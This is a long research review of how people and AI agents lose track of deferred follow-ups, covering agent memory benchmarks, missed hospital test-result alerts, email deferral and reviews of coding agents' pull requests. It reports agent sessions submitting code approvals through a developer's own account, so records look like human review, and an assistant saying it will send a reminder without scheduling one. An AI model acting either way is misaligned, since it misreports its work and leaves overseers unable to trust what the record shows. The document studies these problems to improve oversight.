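Two later methods store each intention as a separate record, so that the model does not have to find it again in a long history. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe one called PRO-MEMORY, published in November. It works in four stages:

1. It picks out future goals from what the user says, such as "share the slides after approval".
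2. It keeps each goal, with links to the messages that support it, until someone fulfils or cancels it.
3. When something new happens, it decides whether to act, wait or look up a missing fact, and whether the goal is already met or no longer applies. A discussion about revising the slides is related to the goal but does not mean that anyone has approved them.
4. It combines the chosen action with whatever the agent was going to do anyway, and retires a one-off goal once the agent has acted on it.

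The table compares its scores on *PM-Bench* with those of the same model without a memory system and those of the best of six other memory systems.

| Model | No memory system | Best other system | PRO-MEMORY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 72.7% | 76.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6% | 64.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 47.8% | 69.1% | 70.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 51.8% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 42.2% | 72.2% | 70.7% |

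Agents did much better with PRO-MEMORY than with no memory system, but its lead over the best rival was smaller and partly due to extra feedback. With the two Claude models, only PRO-MEMORY received feedback from the scorer after each simulated day. In repeated runs on three models, its average lead over the strongest rival was 3.9 points with the feedback and 1.9 without it. Even with the feedback, Sonnet 4.5 missed a quarter of its tasks.

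Bei and colleagues also switched off parts of the method. Discarding unfinished goals whenever a new event arrived lowered the score by only about two points, perhaps because the acting model could still read earlier events. Cutting the links between goals and their supporting messages lowered Haiku 4.5's score by more than eight points and more than doubled its false alarms. Storing a goal seems to help less than recording why it exists and what would make it due. This fits the experiments on people, in which a reminder of the words alone did not help.

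The other method leaves more of the work to ordinary code. In *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, Zhao and Wu (2026) store each intention as a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or cancelled). Code compares times with the clock, filters out intentions that cannot be due yet and updates each intention's status. The model turns what the user wrote into a record and judges whether an event described in words has happened.

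With this store, the model DeepSeek-Chat scored 82.9% on the simulated week, up from 67.7% without it. Its miss rate fell from 57% to zero on tasks from an earlier day and from 56% to 22% on tasks that had been changed. Ordinary memory systems, which retrieve notes that resemble the current situation, lowered the same model's score to between 47% and 58%. The week took 16 minutes to run with the store, instead of about one. Zhao and Wu also report that Gemma-E2B, a model small enough to run on a personal device, went from 4.2% to 66.2%. They count this as beating the best published result, but they compare it with the 65.1% average, and GPT-5.4 and several other models had scored higher individually.

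A record can also help a person correct the agent. In *Neither Layer Alone*, Shen (2026) argues that long-running agents should keep their commitments outside the model, with a status, the conditions under which they still apply, and a time to review or drop them. Suppose an agent has a note saying "email the vendor after confirming approval". If someone withdrew the approval after the last session and the note does not show it, the agent cannot tell that the approval no longer stands. Shen did not test this argument experimentally, but the tests above support part of it, since models handled changed and cancelled tasks badly without such records.

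### A promise and a timer

When the developer tells an AI assistant to remind her about C in ten minutes, it may reply "I will" without scheduling anything. A language model does nothing between the times a program runs it, so no reminder will come unless something starts it again at the tenth minute. If the assistant has used a tool to schedule an alarm, the alarm will ring whether or not the model remembers the request. The reply can look the same in a chat window either way, but she can check whether the reminder appears in a list of scheduled alarms.

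*PM-Bench* makes a model's promises easier to keep than they are in an idle chat, because its software runs the model at each of the 80 steps, giving it a chance to remember. In an idle chat, the model doesn't run. A scheduled program can wake it every half hour, but the model still has to work out what is due. The automatic heartbeats worked this way, and the agents still missed many tasks and did many that were not due. A timer that alerts the developer directly removes the step where those mistakes happen.

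Ordinary software can send reminders when events happen as well as at set times. The program that runs B can send a notice when B stops, and the program that runs her tests can send one when they pass. A model becomes useful when recognizing the trigger requires interpretation, as in "tell me if C's plan starts to involve customer data". But a model may miss the moment or raise a false alarm, so a fixed check in ten minutes is a sensible backup.

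The timer will ring even if C has crashed or she has already read the plan, and it will ring at the time she entered even if that time was wrong. A record of what is pending can cancel the alarm in the first two cases, which is one reason for the status field in Zhao and Wu's store. But a wrong record could silence a reminder she still needs. When missing a check would do serious harm, an unnecessary alarm is less harmful than a missed one.

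### Whether a blocked agent should do the chasing

Agent A, which is waiting for permission to change the database, is probably not the best judge of when to remind the developer. It may not be running while it waits. If it is, it can detect that its own task has stopped, but usually not that she is close to fixing the bug or that C's plan is more urgent. Reminders that are each reasonable can also add up to a nuisance. Four blocked agents that each ask again every five minutes would send her 48 reminders an hour.

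The benchmarks give this argument indirect support. On *PM-Bench*, extra prompting led agents to act at the wrong time more often. ProactiveBench, the other test that Bei and colleagues used, is closer to the question of when to interrupt someone. It consists of 12 recorded streams of people coding or writing, with 233 events, and the agent decides after each event whether to offer help. With PRO-MEMORY, 32% to 44% of the offers were rejected, depending on the model. The rejections came from another model trained to judge as a user would, so the figures only estimate how real people would react.

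Neither benchmark includes an agent that has asked for permission and must decide when to ask again, so neither measures whether blocked agents judge that moment poorly. An offer of help also differs from a request that only the developer can answer, because she can ignore the offer without delaying any work. A direct test would compare agents that choose when to repeat a request with software that repeats it on a fixed schedule, and count forgotten requests and unwanted interruptions.

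The argument also leaves out that A may know something the developer doesn't. Suppose the database can be changed safely only until 16:00, when customers start using it again. A can include that time in its request, along with the proposed change and what will happen if she does nothing. Ordinary software can then remind her at 15:45, even if A is no longer running.

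## Follow-ups lost in hospital and e-mail inboxes

Even when agent A's request includes a deadline, it joins a list of other notices, and the developer has to come back to it. Doctors have worked from similar lists for more than 20 years. When a scan or blood test is abnormal, software puts an alert in the doctor's electronic inbox. The doctor must read it, decide what the patient needs and arrange it, usually between appointments. Because the alert and the patient's later treatment are both on file, researchers can count the missed follow-ups.

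### Opened, then left undone

Much of this research comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) tracked 1,196 alerts about seriously abnormal scans at a VA hospital in Houston and its five satellite clinics. Software recorded whether anyone opened each alert within two weeks. After four weeks, a reviewer who did not know which alerts doctors had opened searched the patients' records for any response, such as a further test. If the reviewer found none, the researchers telephoned the doctor. *Notification of Abnormal Lab Test Results In An Electronic Medical Record* (Singh and Thomas, 2010) used a similar method for 1,163 alerts about four kinds of blood test.

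| | Scans (Singh and colleagues) | Blood tests (Singh and Thomas) |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,196 | 1,163 |
| Time allowed for follow-up | 4 weeks | 30 days |
| Not opened within two weeks | 18.1% | 10.2% |
| No follow-up in time | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| No follow-up, opened alerts only | 7.3% | 6.4% |
| No follow-up, unopened alerts only | 9.7% | 10.1% |

Opening an alert made little difference to whether doctors followed up. The gap between opened and unopened alerts was not statistically significant in either study. Across both studies, doctors failed to follow up 138 of 2,023 opened alerts (6.8%) and 33 of 336 unopened ones (9.8%). This combined difference is borderline significant, so opening an alert may help slightly. But about four in five of the alerts that doctors failed to follow up had been opened.

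Doctors still followed up on 196 of the 217 scan alerts that nobody opened, because they learned the results in other ways. Sometimes the radiologist telephoned, or a doctor read the report during the patient's next visit. Trainees, who spent at most a day in the clinic every two weeks, left about half of their alerts unopened, and a colleague often looked after the patient instead.

The VA's software removed an alert from the doctor's list as soon as the doctor opened it, whether or not they had ordered anything. Singh and colleagues recommended keeping each alert on the screen until the doctor signs a statement of what they have done about it.

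The records contained no response to 131 scan alerts. The researchers judged that 20 of these needed none, for example because the patient was already receiving the right care. They telephoned about the other 111 and confirmed 92 misses. Without the calls, they would have overstated the number of misses by about a fifth. They also urged the doctors to act on the 92, and within a week the doctors had done so in half of the cases. Nine months later, 26 of the 92 scans had led to a new diagnosis, 11 of them cancer.

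### Causes that leave evidence

Unclear responsibility is one of the easier causes to detect. When someone other than the patient's regular doctor ordered a scan, the software alerted both of them. This was meant as a safeguard, but alerts sent to two people had about twice the odds of going without follow-up, after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the alerts. Seven of the doctors they telephoned volunteered that the follow-up was someone else's job.

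Too many alerts is another cause, though the evidence comes mostly from clinicians' own reports. I.M. Matters' *'Information overload' may cause missed EHR alerts* (2013) describes a survey of VA primary care clinicians, 2,590 of whom replied (52% of those invited). Almost 30% said that in the past year they had missed abnormal results and so delayed a patient's care. Respondents reported a median of 63 alerts a day, and 70% said they received more than they could manage. Those 70% had about twice the odds of reporting a missed result, but the reported number of alerts did not predict misses. Whether clinicians could keep up seems to matter more than how many alerts they received. However, the survey asked about overload and misses at the same time, so people who remembered a miss may have been more likely to say they were overloaded.

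In *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* (Hysong, Sawhney and colleagues, 2011), a doctor in one of the six focus groups reported receiving 60 to 70 alerts a day and spending two to three minutes on each. That comes to between two and three and a half hours a day, with no time set aside for it.

*Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* (Powell, Sittig and colleagues, 2020) examined 88 internal VA investigations of late diagnoses in which computer systems had played a part. The median delay was six months in cases where the delay could be calculated. The categories overlap, so one case can appear in several rows.

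| What the investigators found | Cases, out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Someone received a notification but did not act on it | 34 |
| Too many notifications | 20 |
| Nobody covered for an absent colleague | 18 |
| The software never created a notification | 15 |
| Unclear who should follow up | 11 |
| The notification disappeared on opening | 6 |

These counts cannot show how common each cause is, because they include only delays that somebody discovered and chose to investigate.

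### Where forgetting would be hidden

Powell and colleagues' list does not include forgetting, though it may still have happened. The VA trains its investigators to look for faults in the system rather than in individuals, so a doctor who read a result, meant to order a scan and forgot would probably fall under "did not act".

The six cases of disappearing notifications most closely resemble the forgetting that psychologists study. A doctor opened a notification, was interrupted, and lost track of the result because the software had taken it off the list, leaving no reminder. The interruption came between forming the intention and acting on it, which is when interruptions did harm in the red-screen experiments.

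Clinicians act as if they expect to forget follow-ups. Hysong and colleagues' participants complained that the software couldn't track a result once they had dealt with its alert, or remind them to check whether a patient had gone for a further test. Some kept reminders on paper, and others deliberately left a progress note unsigned so that the software would send them an alert about it. In *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays* (2007), 34% of VA clinicians said they used paper logs alongside electronic notifications to avoid missing results.

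The two studies of alerts give a rough upper limit on how often doctors read a result, intended to act and then forgot for a whole month. About 6% of all the alerts (138 of 2,359) were opened but had no follow-up a month later. These include any cases where the doctor forgot, but also any where the doctor misread the result, thought a colleague would handle it or kept putting it off. The records don't distinguish these cases, and although the researchers telephoned the doctors behind the missed scans, collecting their reasons was not part of the study. The 6% excludes anyone who forgot for two weeks and then remembered.

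### Results that arrive after the patient has left

Some test results arrive when nobody is waiting for them. *Patient safety concerns arising from test results that return after hospital discharge* (2005) covers 2,644 patients discharged from two teaching hospitals, 41% of whom had results that arrived after they had gone home. A reviewing physician judged that 191 of the 2,033 late results (9.4%) might require action.

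The researchers then asked the patients' doctors about 155 of these results and received 105 answers. The doctors had not known about 65 of the results (62%), and they agreed that eight of the 65 needed urgent action. This study measured awareness and set no time limit for follow-up, so its 62% is not comparable with the 7% of alerts that went without follow-up. Forgetting probably does not explain most of the 65 cases, since a doctor cannot forget a result they never saw. The doctors may have forgotten that a test was still pending, but the survey figures do not show how often.

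More recent evidence suggests that doctors often do not know whether they have missed a test result. In *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* (2026), a small survey at a children's hospital, 11 of 25 senior physicians said they had missed results in the past year, and another 11 were unsure.

A developer is in a similar position if she finishes a project while agent B is still running a last set of tests. By the time B reports a failure, she has moved on to other work, or a colleague who doesn't know B was running has taken over.

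### Programs that search for missed results

Another remedy is to search for missing follow-ups instead of relying on alerts. HealthDay's *EHR Triggers Cut Time to Diagnostic Cancer Evaluation* (2015) describes a VA trial by Daniel Murphy and colleagues in which a program searched patients' records for abnormal findings with no follow-up, and people checked the records it selected. This led to earlier diagnostic tests for patients with signs of colorectal or prostate cancer.

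Later trials have been less encouraging. Zubkoff, Zimolzak and colleagues (2024), in *A Virtual Breakthrough Series Collaborative for Missed Test Results*, gave VA medical centers similar search programs and six months of coaching, with randomly assigned start times. In the 11 participating centers, the average follow-up rate for results suggesting colorectal cancer was 76% before the coaching and 75% during it. For lung cancer, it was 72% before and 69% during. Using a statistical model, the researchers found no effect of the coaching on either rate.

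The program flagged 25% of the abnormal colorectal results and 33% of the lung results as possibly missed, far more than the 7% or 8% in the earlier studies. One likely reason is that nobody read the patients' records or called the doctors to confirm the misses. The program also covered less alarming results, such as blood counts that suggested a lack of iron.

Zubkoff and colleagues could not ensure that the centers acted on the program's findings. The centers chose their own improvements from a long list. Ten gave patients easier access to their results and six cut down on unimportant notifications, but none gave clinicians more time to review results. The pandemic also pulled staff away. At the center with the lowest starting rate, follow-up of colorectal results rose from 28% to 56%, although unusually low rates tend to rise on their own.

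An Australian trial had a similar result. In *Future Health Today and patients at risk of undiagnosed cancer*, software in general practices picked out patients whose blood tests suggested a risk of cancer and recommended what to do next. After 12 months, practices with the software had followed up 76% of these patients and the other practices 70%, according to *Implementation of a Quality Improvement and Clinical Decision Support Tool*. The software's estimated effect was only 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

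Tracking may work better when the software alerts people to overdue items. *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines for the Management and Follow-Up* reviews attempts to get patients with small spots on a lung scan to return for further checks. Systems that automatically alerted clinicians to missed checks raised follow-up by an average factor of 2.18, compared with 1.52 for systems that did not. Each average comes from only three studies, which defined a completed follow-up in different ways.

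### Messages marked for later

Office e-mail may be a closer match than test results for the everyday part of a review queue, because test results are more serious than most of what agents send. For *Characterizing and Predicting Email Deferral Behavior*, Sarrafzadeh, Awadallah and colleagues (2019) interviewed 15 Microsoft employees about messages they had seen and left for later, then analysed two weeks of activity by 40,000 users of Outlook on the web.

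The interviewees mostly put a message off because answering it would take time or effort. They also considered who had sent it, how urgent it was, how busy they were and how many other people had received it. When there were several recipients, some left the message in the hope that someone else would reply, much like the doctors who shared an alert. In the logs, the deferral rate rose from about 3% for people with one meeting to 4% for those with five.

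To find a message again, people marked it as unread, flagged it, left it in an otherwise empty inbox or blocked out time in a calendar. People with crowded inboxes flagged messages that were pending, while those who kept their inboxes clear flagged important or urgent ones. One interviewee thought a flag should show "what kind of later it is".

It is harder to tell from the logs how often people forget. Sarrafzadeh and colleagues counted a message as deferred only if the user replied to it or forwarded it in a later session. By that definition, 16% of users deferred at least one message on a typical weekday, and 3% of all messages were deferred. Neither figure includes messages that people put off and never answered or forwarded.

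Sarrafzadeh and colleagues came closer with 10,551 messages that people had flagged or marked as unread. Excluding those the user answered on first reading, only about 14% were replied to or forwarded in a later session. They infer that people often do not go back to messages they mark. But the other 86% were not all forgotten. Interviewees said they sometimes dealt with a message by phone, in person or in a new thread, and some replies may have come after the two weeks ended.

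People left most deferred messages unmarked. Of the messages they answered later, they had marked about 5% as unread and flagged fewer than 4%. They presumably remembered the rest or came across them again in the inbox.

### What carries over to agents

The finding about opened alerts applies most directly to supervising agents. If a tool clears the notice "B has finished" when the developer opens it, and D interrupts her before she reads the code, her list no longer shows that B needs a review. The tool could keep B on the list until she accepts the code, rejects it or sets a new time to review it. If two people supervise the same agents, each review should have one named owner, because doctors' follow-up was no safer when alerts had a second recipient.

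The 7% figure does not apply to supervising agents. Radiologists had already picked out the 1% of scans that needed attention, whereas an agent's notice often looks the same whether it concerns a spelling correction or a change to customer records. The doctors also had a month to follow up, while a check on C's plan may be useful for only a few minutes.

Doctors also get second chances to remember a follow-up, which a developer may not. A patient can call back or come in for something else. One of the e-mail users counted on senders to write again or drop by if a matter became urgent. Agent A gives the developer a weaker reminder by staying visibly stopped until she answers, unless a default rule lets it go ahead without her. Agent C carries on with its plan, so she gets no such reminder from it.

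A nightly search like the VA's could find B's code, because software can compare finished changes with recorded approvals. It could find the forgotten check on C only if the developer had recorded that she meant to make one. The trials also suggest that someone needs time to act on what the search finds.

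## Repository records and activity logs of agent work

A program can search for unread agent code only where both the finished work and any response to it are recorded, as they are in public software projects. Coding agents often submit work to these projects as a pull request, a proposed change that waits on a site such as GitHub until someone merges it into the project's code or closes it unmerged. GitHub records when the request opened, every comment and approval, which account made each one, and how and when the request ended. If agent B submits its code this way and nobody responds, a researcher can still find the unanswered request a year later.

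Most studies of these pull requests use one public collection, AIDev, which covers five coding agents. Its most-used part contains 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub users' marks of interest). *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) dates them to between 24 December 2024 and 30 July 2025. The studies therefore describe the agents and habits of that time, and any agreement between them is partly due to counting the same requests.

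### Closed without an answer

In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) found that people or bots had merged 71.5% of the requests in the collection and closed 21.6% without merging them. The other 6.9% were still open. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) labelled 600 of the rejected requests by hand to find out why agents' code doesn't get merged. Of these, 38 were no longer accessible. The table shows the main reason each of the others was rejected.

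| Main reason for rejection | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No meaningful human response | 228 |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 |
| Failed automated checks | 99 |
| Wrong or incomplete code | 34 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Only setup or test content | 13 |
| Other, such as the wrong branch or a licence problem | 22 |

The largest group, 228 of 600 requests (38%), had been acted on only by bots or not at all. Many of these requests had been inactive for a long time or had closed automatically. Ehsani and colleagues conclude that most unmerged agent requests fail because reviewers abandon them, but abandonment was only the most common reason and accounted for less than half of the requests.

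These figures give a rough idea of how many agent requests never got an answer. If the 38% held for every closed request, about 8% of the collection would have closed unanswered, and the open requests would add at most another 7%. The 8% is uncertain because the researchers balanced their sample across the five agents, which differ greatly in how many requests they submit. The 7% includes some requests that had been open for only a few hours, since Russo found that the last recorded closure came less than four hours after the last request opened.

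A request that gets no answer has not necessarily been forgotten. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 353 rejected requests from the collection's more popular projects, excluding those that only bots had reviewed. They found a clear fault in the agent's work in 126 cases and workflow reasons, such as duplication, testing or long inactivity, in another 110. They found no reason for the remaining 117, a third of the sample, often because the request had closed without a comment. They did not count these as failures by the agent, since a reviewer may close a request because priorities have changed or a project convention rules it out, without recording why. A developer who closes B's request this way has made a decision about it, so she has not forgotten it.

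### Merged without a review

Russo found that 57.7% of agents' merged pull requests had been merged within six minutes of opening, while those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. In the same projects, 9.6% of agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's.

The fastest merges come mostly from OpenAI's Codex. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) report in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* that 28.3% of agent pull requests were merged within a minute. The share was 42.9% for Codex and 2.9% or less for Claude, Devin and GitHub Copilot. These instant merges tended to be smaller than other requests, with a median of 68 changed lines compared with 104, and they touched critical configuration files less often (7.1% compared with 18.4%). Still, nearly 700 requests that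 touched such files were merged within a minute.

Codex, Cursor and Claude Code submit pull requests through the account of the developer who launched them. The developer may have read the code in the agent's own window before the pull request reached GitHub, and GitHub does not let people formally approve their own pull requests. The GitHub record therefore may not show whether the developer read the code.

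The comparison between agents and people also depends on which projects researchers include. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted reviews in the whole collection and then only in projects that had requests from both agents and people. The percentages in the table are calculated from their counts, as shares of all requests in each column.

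| | All agent requests | Agent requests in shared projects | Human requests in shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviews from AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one human reviewer | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the whole collection, most agent requests got no review. In shared projects, agent requests were slightly more likely than people's to be reviewed, and about equally likely to be reviewed by a person. Many projects that merge agents' code without review may therefore review very little of anyone's code. Russo's results also suggest that the project matters. After allowing for the size and type of the change, which agent made it, and several features of the project, about two-fifths of the variation in how long agent requests stayed open came from differences between projects.

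A human reviewer listed in the record may not have evaluated the code. In the shared projects, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with less than 2% on people's requests. Duma and colleagues' remaining category mixes detailed criticism with comments as brief as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

Newer records suggest that merging without review has become less common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied a different collection of public projects and found that the share of merged agent requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same share as for people's requests. They interpret the drop as developers giving up an early willingness to merge agents' work unchecked.

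But Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers commented less and approved more over time. Both trends could be real if more projects came to expect a review while each reviewer became less thorough. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's also depends on whether the developer who launched the agent counts as the code's reviewer or its author. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, that developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent requests, while 21.5% of people's requests had no independent reviewer.

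Merging without review usually differs from forgetting a deferred review, because a person or an automatic rule has dealt with the pull request. The exception is when a developer merges B's code and intends to read it later. GitHub then shows the pull request as merged, and there is no record that she still plans to review it unless she wrote that down.

### What an approval proves

A recorded approval does not prove that a person read the code either. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines this at Bashi AI, a London company whose software helps credit funds analyse borrowers' documents. Manji is the technical lead of its three-person engineering team and ran many agent sessions in parallel, mostly through his own GitHub account. The company wanted to show auditors that someone other than the author had approved each change. Manji compared GitHub's records of 786 merged requests, from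 21 July to 16 October 2026, with the saved transcripts of his agent sessions.

From 3 October, GitHub enforced the rule without interruption on the main branch, the shared version of the code. All 263 merges into it, excluding routine bot updates, had an approval from an account other than the author's and had passed the required check. But 71 of them (27%) relied only on an approval that an agent session had submitted through Manji's account. Of those 71 changes, 57 also carried a marker of agent involvement.

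GitHub recorded all 71 as ordinary approvals by the technical lead. Manji says that he made some of the decisions himself and had a session pass them on, left others to the session, and kept no note of which was which. Nobody can now tell which of the 71 approvals were human decisions. The other 192 merges may not all have had a full human review either. One engineer used agents to read changes and draft reviews, then checked their findings and decided what to post.

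The case also provides something close to a count of deferred reviews. In the last days of September and the first two days of October, the team worked under the approval rule but switched enforcement off for individual merges, mostly during an urgent security fix. Eighteen merges went in without the evidence the rule required. Fourteen got their approval afterwards and four never did. The records don't show whether anyone forgot the four missing approvals, thought them unnecessary or ran out of time. An agent may also have submitted some of the late approvals. Still, the case shows that when a merge no longer has to wait for a review, someone has to remember to do the review later, and some reviews never take place.

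When code changed after approval, GitHub cancelled the approval and normally blocked the merge until someone approved again, so nobody had to remember that a second approval was due. This happened to 106 approvals on 84 requests. Reviewers approved 83 of the 84 again before the merge, and the other, a release during the security fix, was approved five hours after it. The rule did not ensure a careful reading, and one engineer described re-approving unchanged code as "close to zero effort".

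A reviewer can also lose a follow-up by putting it in the text of an approval. On 16 October, an engineer approved two agent-built changes on the condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged before anyone had met the condition. The engineer later submitted the fix for one of them separately. Manji recommends that reviewers put such conditions in a formal request for changes instead. If the developer approves B's code "provided the tests cover refunds", she has to remember the tests herself, because her approval already allows the code to be merged.

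Manji's findings come from one small company, and he was studying his own approvals. But he had agent transcripts, which studies of public projects lack, and without them the 71 approvals would have looked like evidence of human review.

### Follow-ups that stop halfway

Dao and colleagues looked at 2,364 agent requests that had received human feedback. In 3.8% of them, about 90, more than 14 days passed after the feedback without anyone adding a further change, and the request was rejected. The researchers call this "ghosting" and attribute it to agents that cannot handle subjective feedback.

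Another possible explanation is that the developer forgot to pass the feedback on. A finished agent does not receive feedback until something starts it again. Reviewers can restart some agents by addressing them in a comment, but with others the developer who launched the agent has to relay the feedback. If she reads the comment, means to give it to B and then turns to D, the record shows that B never replied. Dao and colleagues' definition does not distinguish this case from one in which the agent received the feedback and failed to respond.

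The 3.8% probably also excludes some abandoned follow-ups. It counts only rejected requests, and Dao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out inactive open ones. A request that both sides have forgotten is especially likely to stay open, unless the project closes inactive requests automatically.

People's pull requests also stall. In *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?*, Rahman, Akter and colleagues (2026) studied 14,234 stalled requests, about 1.2% of the 1.2 million in 19 popular projects that use a bot to mark and close inactive requests. General comments on the stalled requests pointed to missing responses, delayed feedback and unclear follow-up, while comments on particular lines of code pointed to technical obstacles such as failing checks and incompatible software versions.

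Unclear follow-up is as much a problem of responsibility as of memory. After a reviewer comments "this might break the login page", the reviewer may expect the author to investigate while the author waits to hear whether a change is necessary. It is hard to say that either forgot, because it is possible that neither intended to act. Rahman and colleagues recommend stating explicitly who must act next.

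Khatoonabadi and colleagues studied 354 abandoned pull requests and found that most contributors had not explained why they abandoned them, according to Rahman and colleagues.

### How long agents wait for people

Pull requests show only the work an agent submits. They omit agent A's request to change the database, the pause before the developer answers, and the check on agent C's plan. A company's internal activity logs can record some of this. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) examines the staff of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report, the researchers combined logs of AI use with calendars, internal messages, employment records, surveys and 17 interviews.

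By August 2026, interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026) explains that the figure adds up the hours of agents running side by side, so three agents working for one hour count as three hours, and six times the hours does not mean six times the output. 腾讯科技 adds that the ratio leaves out agents that run entirely on their own.

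The ratio does not show how many agents a person runs at once. Suppose an employee works 40 hours a week and her agents work 240. If the agents worked only while she did, an average of six would run at once. If they worked evenly through the 168 hours of the week, the average would be 1.4. A company-wide ratio may also reflect a few people with dozens of agents and many with one or two.

Public repository records are no better at showing how many agents one person runs at once. Russo points out that one agent product can run many instances through a single account. The machine of one heavy user, Manji, held 2,172 session files with activity between 14 September and 16 October 2026, or about 66 a day, though some of these probably belong to helpers that other sessions had started. The daily figure also doesn't measure how many sessions overlapped.

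*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article about the study, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Elapsed time normally includes meetings, meals and nights, so this figure is not a measure of overdue reviews. For example, an agent that finishes at 18:00 and gets its next instruction at 09:00 the next day has waited 15 hours, though nobody neglected it.

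The study's figures suggest that much of the waiting happens in sessions that stay open overnight or after people have finished with them. If the six agent hours include only working time, and the 80% of time spent waiting covers the same sessions, then the six hours are the remaining 20% of session time. Agents would therefore also wait 24 hours for each hour an employee works. If all the waiting took place during working hours, the average employee would have 24 agents waiting for her at once, which is probably not the case.

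An agent can also wait because nobody needs anything more from it. Once B has finished a task and the developer has read the result, its session may stay open with no review pending. The 80% figure presumably includes both this kind of waiting and the wait for an answer to A's request. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, observes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't matter, a long wait may do no harm.

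The study has stronger evidence that people lack the time to review everything. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. Much of that output must therefore go unread, and a forgotten review would be hard to tell from the many that nobody intended to do.

Employees have responded by spending more effort on managing the agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that this "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools that show what they are doing, rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions. According to 爱范儿, one engineer set up an AI assistant to filter requests from his other agents. These tools might help people keep track of pending reviews, but the figures do not show whether they do. An assistant that filters requests might also hide one that its owner would have wanted to see.

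Anthropic is an unusual workplace because it makes the agents and encourages its staff to use them heavily. One employee described "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that other workplaces may be heading the same way, but Anthropic's ratios probably overstate how much people elsewhere use agents today.

### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose B's code has gone without a recorded review for a month. The developer may have forgotten the review, decided against it, never been responsible for it, known the code was only a test, or read the code without leaving a comment. The table shows what a pull request usually reveals in each case and what other records would be needed.

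| Explanation | What the pull request shows | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | No response, or a late one | A note, reminder or calendar entry from when she put the review off, and no return to it |
| Declined | Often a closure without a comment | The account that closed it and a reason chosen from a short list |
| Never assigned | No named reviewer | The list of people whom the author or software asked to review it |
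| A test | Sometimes a revealing title, such as "testing DO NOT MERGE" | A label that the agent or developer adds at the start |
| Read without a comment | A merge or closure with no review | A log of who opened the changed files, and for how long |

Some of these records are easy to keep. GitHub already lets an author ask a particular person for a review, so researchers could leave out requests that nobody was responsible for reviewing. A label could identify tests. The reading log is harder to keep, because a file can stay open while the developer is away and many people would object to software that tracks what they read. It would also have to cover the agent's own window, where the developer may have read B's code before it reached GitHub.

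Even with all of these, a lack of activity would not show that the supervisor had forgotten the review, because she might have remembered it every morning and not had time for it. Researchers would also need a record of her intention and her own account, soon afterwards, of what became of it, as in Haas and colleagues' diary study.

An agent dashboard could have a "review later" button that records which review a developer put off and when. Comparing these records with later activity would show how many of those reviews never happened. The dashboard could ask the developer about each missed review the next day, before she had time to reconstruct a reason. It would miss any review she put off without pressing the button, and those may be the ones she is most likely to forget.

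Reminders like the telephone calls to the Houston doctors could provide another test. A researcher could remind a random half of a group of developers about their old unanswered requests. If many more of the reminded developers than the others responded promptly, that would suggest that they had forgotten the requests or never seen them. A log of who had opened each request before the reminder would help separate those two explanations. But a reminder also adds pressure, and might persuade someone to do a review she had remembered and chosen to leave.

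Manji argues that an agent should not be able to write the record meant to prove a person's decision, because the record would then be only the agent's claim. He recommends separate accounts for agents and a rule that only people's approvals count. If the developer's agents can press "reviewed" through her account, a log could show that she returned to every deferred review when she had returned to none.

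The records also have to last. Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days, so Manji could not reconstruct who had issued approvals in the first weeks of his study. If an unread change caused trouble three months later, he would have GitHub's record of the approval but not the transcript of the session in which a person or an agent decided to give it.

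## Interviews, surveys and tool trials with people who run several agents

Interviews and surveys can reveal what a developer meant to do about an agent's work, while a log can show only what she did. Several groups have interviewed or surveyed people who supervise agents, and two have also run experiments. None of the groups counted forgotten reviews, but the answers show how people find out that an agent needs them and what happens when they return to it.

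### Noticing that an agent is waiting

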